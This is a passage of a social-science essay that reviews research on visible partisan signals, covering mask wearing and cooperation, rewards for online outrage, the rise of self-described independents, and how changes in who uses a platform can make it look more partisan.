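| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| Signalling | The gap grows when people expect their own side to see them |
| Beliefs about risk | The gap shrinks among people who think they face the same danger |
| Leaders' advice | The gap changes after a party's leaders change their advice |
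| Local rules | The gap shrinks among people who live under the same rules |

Differences in local rules alone can produce a partisan gap in mask wearing. Suppose 95 per cent of people wear masks where the law requires them and 75 per cent do elsewhere, regardless of party. If 70 per cent of Democrats but only 40 per cent of Republicans live under such a law, 89 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans will wear masks.

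Powdthavee and colleagues cite a nationally representative study from April and May 2020 in which Democrats saw more danger in Covid-19 than Republicans did and were more willing to take precautions. The review in *The Social Meanings of Artifacts* mentions research from Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States in which people who saw a greater risk wore masks more often. Older people, women and city dwellers also tended to wear them more in most of the countries studied. But people may take their view of the risk from their party, so a link between perceived risk and mask-wearing doesn't rule out an effect of party identity.

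Official advice may have mattered too. In an analysis of tweets that Powdthavee and colleagues cite, Democrats' and Republicans' feelings about masks diverged sharply on 3 April 2020 and stayed apart. That day the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reversed its position and recommended masks. Donald Trump announced the new advice and said he wouldn't follow it, so the timing doesn't show how much of the divergence was due to the agency's advice and how much to his example. The divergence is also consistent with the outgroup aversion in Smaldino and Jones's epidemic model.

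Powdthavee and colleagues had the participants play a game for real money to find out how people treated each other. Two players each chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting paid more whatever the other player did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. The participants first played with no mention of masks, and later played knowing whether their partner wore one.

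| What participants knew about their partner | Wearers who cooperated | Non-wearers who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 69% |
| The partner wore masks | 76% | 53% |
| The partner didn't wear masks | 44% | 69% |

Wearers were no more cooperative than non-wearers until they knew whether their partner wore a mask. Non-wearers favoured other non-wearers, which they should not have done if people had taken a mask simply as a sign of a cooperative person. These results are good evidence that mask wearing affected how people treated each other, but the evidence is much stronger for wearers than for non-wearers. There were only 59 non-wearers, so the difference between 53 and 69 per cent is about ten people.

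Party explained little of this favouritism. Non-wearers were 23 percentage points less likely than wearers to cooperate with a masked partner, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and income. When the researchers also adjusted for party differences in how people treated masked and unmasked partners, the gap fell only to 21 points. Mask-wearing may have become an identity in its own right, or wearers may have wanted to punish people they considered reckless, whatever their party.

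Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that masks divided people more than vaccination did because strangers can see masks. In earlier experiments, both vaccinated and unvaccinated people had treated the vaccinated better. Democrats still favoured vaccination more than Republicans did, although a vaccination is normally invisible. The parties can evidently differ over a health measure that gives people little opportunity to signal. The gap in mask wearing might therefore also have arisen without signalling, even if masks then made it easier for people to favour their own side.

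The meaning of a mask varied from place to place. Cartaud, Quesque and Coello (2020), in *Wearing a face mask against Covid-19*, showed 457 French participants human-like characters and asked how close they would be willing to stand. On average, participants accepted a shorter distance from masked characters, whom they saw as more trustworthy than unmasked ones. The researchers weren't studying politics, so the French parties may still have differed over masks.

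### Rewards for outrage

People also show their side by what they condemn, and likes and shares could encourage them to do so more often. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, and the other half about an airline that had a passenger dragged off a plane.

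When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted, their number of followers, the outrage they had recently expressed and the approval their other tweets received. Approval also encouraged outrage in two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, with a total of 240 participants, so shocking news that raised both approval and outrage is unlikely to explain the whole link between them.

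This is evidence that feedback affects senders, but the loop looks weak. Users expressed more outrage when they got more approval than their average over the previous week, so a steady number of likes may not keep increasing their outrage. If someone's usual five likes doubled ten times, to more than 5,000, and each doubling added a lasting 2.5 per cent to their outrage, they would end up expressing only about 28 per cent more than at the start. The effect was stronger among people who had been tweeting for less time, so newcomers may learn faster.

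Likes and shares had less effect on users' outrage in politically extreme networks, where outrage was more common. Brady and colleagues suggest that people there are guided by what others post. Approval may therefore increase outrage more among moderate users than among the most committed ones. The program also counted outrage at airlines, so the study doesn't isolate displays of political identity.

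People may read more anger into online posts than the writers feel. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were about something they had just posted, and found that observers consistently overestimated the outrage. Observers could therefore come to think the two sides are more hostile than they are, even if nobody's feelings have changed.

### Hidden partisans or unhappy ones

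Most Americans display neither a lawn sign nor a party in their online bio, and those who display either tend to hold stronger views. Similarly, Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, finds in national surveys that the most partisan social media users also post the most about politics. A party's visible supporters can therefore mislead observers, as in Sarkar and Hadfield's model. But some people who display nothing may be hiding strong views.

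In *Everybody Hates Partisans*, a chapter of their book *Independent Politics*, Klar and Krupnikov (2016) write that Americans think so badly of partisans that they don't want to work with them or live near them. They argue that many people therefore hide a party preference behind the label "independent". An average of 42 per cent of Americans used this label in Gallup's 2015 polls. By early 2026 the share had reached a record 45 per cent, according to the Maxwell School's *Dunaway Quoted in Bloomberg Article on Political Independents and Partisanship* (2026).

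Klar and Krupnikov describe some of their experiments in HuffPost. They asked one group of participants to choose the party label that would make the best impression, and another group to choose the one that would make the worst. Nearly 60 per cent of the first group chose "independent", while a large majority of the second chose a party. This shows that people know which label is more respectable, but not that they choose their own label for that reason. In other experiments, people who had read about disagreement between the parties became less likely to call themselves strong partisans. They may have been hiding their attachment or may have lost some of it.

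Tolkin (2026), in *Reluctant Partisans, not Undercover Partisans*, followed the same people from 2016 to 2022 to test whether partisans start calling themselves independent to avoid disapproval or because they are frustrated with their party. Petrova (2026), in *Frustration, not fear of judgment, drives the rise of independent voters*, reports that 1,293 of the 4,941 participants called themselves partisan in at least one of the eight surveys and independent in another. If people switch to avoid disapproval, they should tend to do so when they find politics less civil or become less willing to talk to people who disagree with them. Tolkin found no significant evidence of either pattern. People did tend to become independents when they came to like their own party or its presidential candidate less.

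Tolkin concludes that the number of independents is rising because people dislike both parties, not because they want to hide a preference. The panel is better evidence than the experiments about why people switch, since it compares each person with their own earlier answers. It provides little evidence about people who have called themselves independent for decades to avoid arguments, or young voters who never adopt a party label. The two explanations also overlap, since someone embarrassed by their party may rate it lower and would then look disappointed in Tolkin's data. In *You're Making Us Look Bad*, Connors, Carlson and Webster (2026) study this kind of embarrassment, which they expect to make people distance themselves from their party.

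Two other studies suggest that independents aren't all alike. Allamong, Beutel and Jeong analysed what Americans said they disliked about the parties in surveys from 1984 to 2020. Independents who lean towards a party sounded more like other independents than like its declared supporters, which fits Tolkin's view. But independents were also more likely than partisans to complain about partisan conflict, which Klar and Krupnikov think drives people to hide their partisanship. The Polarization Research Lab summarises work that divides leaners into two groups. Those who see themselves mainly as independents have strong political opinions and are more often Democrats, while those who are disappointed with their party are more often Republicans. In Tolkin's panel, too, growing disagreement with a party's policies led only Republicans to drop the label.

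If Tolkin is right, the spread of the label "independent" needn't mean that people dislike their opponents any less. Suppose a Democrat rates Democrats at 70 degrees and Republicans at 20. If their rating of Democrats falls to 45, the gap between the two ratings shrinks from 50 degrees to 25, and they may start to call themselves an independent even though they feel just as cold towards Republicans as before.

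### Who remains, and what changes first

A platform can look more partisan over time without any of its users changing. Suppose 20 of its 100 users are strong partisans and the rest are casual users. If half the casual users leave, the partisans' share rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Törnberg's comparison of surveys from 2020 and 2024 suggests that casual users are withdrawing while partisans continue to post. Rogers and Jones partly avoided this problem by following the same users for four years, but they could only follow people who kept tweeting.

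The political balance of a platform can also change quickly. Törnberg finds that posting on Twitter, now called X, swung by nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats towards Republicans between 2020 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site’s politics* (2025) reports that Republicans now view the site far more positively than Democrats do. A fall in the number of bios containing the word "Democrat" since 2019 could therefore simply mean that Democrats had left. The experiment that moved hostile posts in people's feeds on X avoided this problem because users were assigned at random to have their feeds changed.

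It is also hard to tell whether displays lead to hostility or the reverse. Someone may dislike Republicans more after putting up a Democratic sign, or put up the sign because they already dislike Republicans. Data on the same people over time can at least show which changed first. Zimmerman, Cikara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Polarization via the Relationship between Political Attitudes and Partisan Strength*, find that Americans' attitudes on issues may become more extreme before their attachment to a party grows stronger, especially among partisans who call themselves moderate. If people usually announce their party only once they feel strongly attached to it, many new displays come from people whose attitudes had already become more extreme. Those displays might still affect neighbours, but they can't have caused the earlier change in the people who made them.
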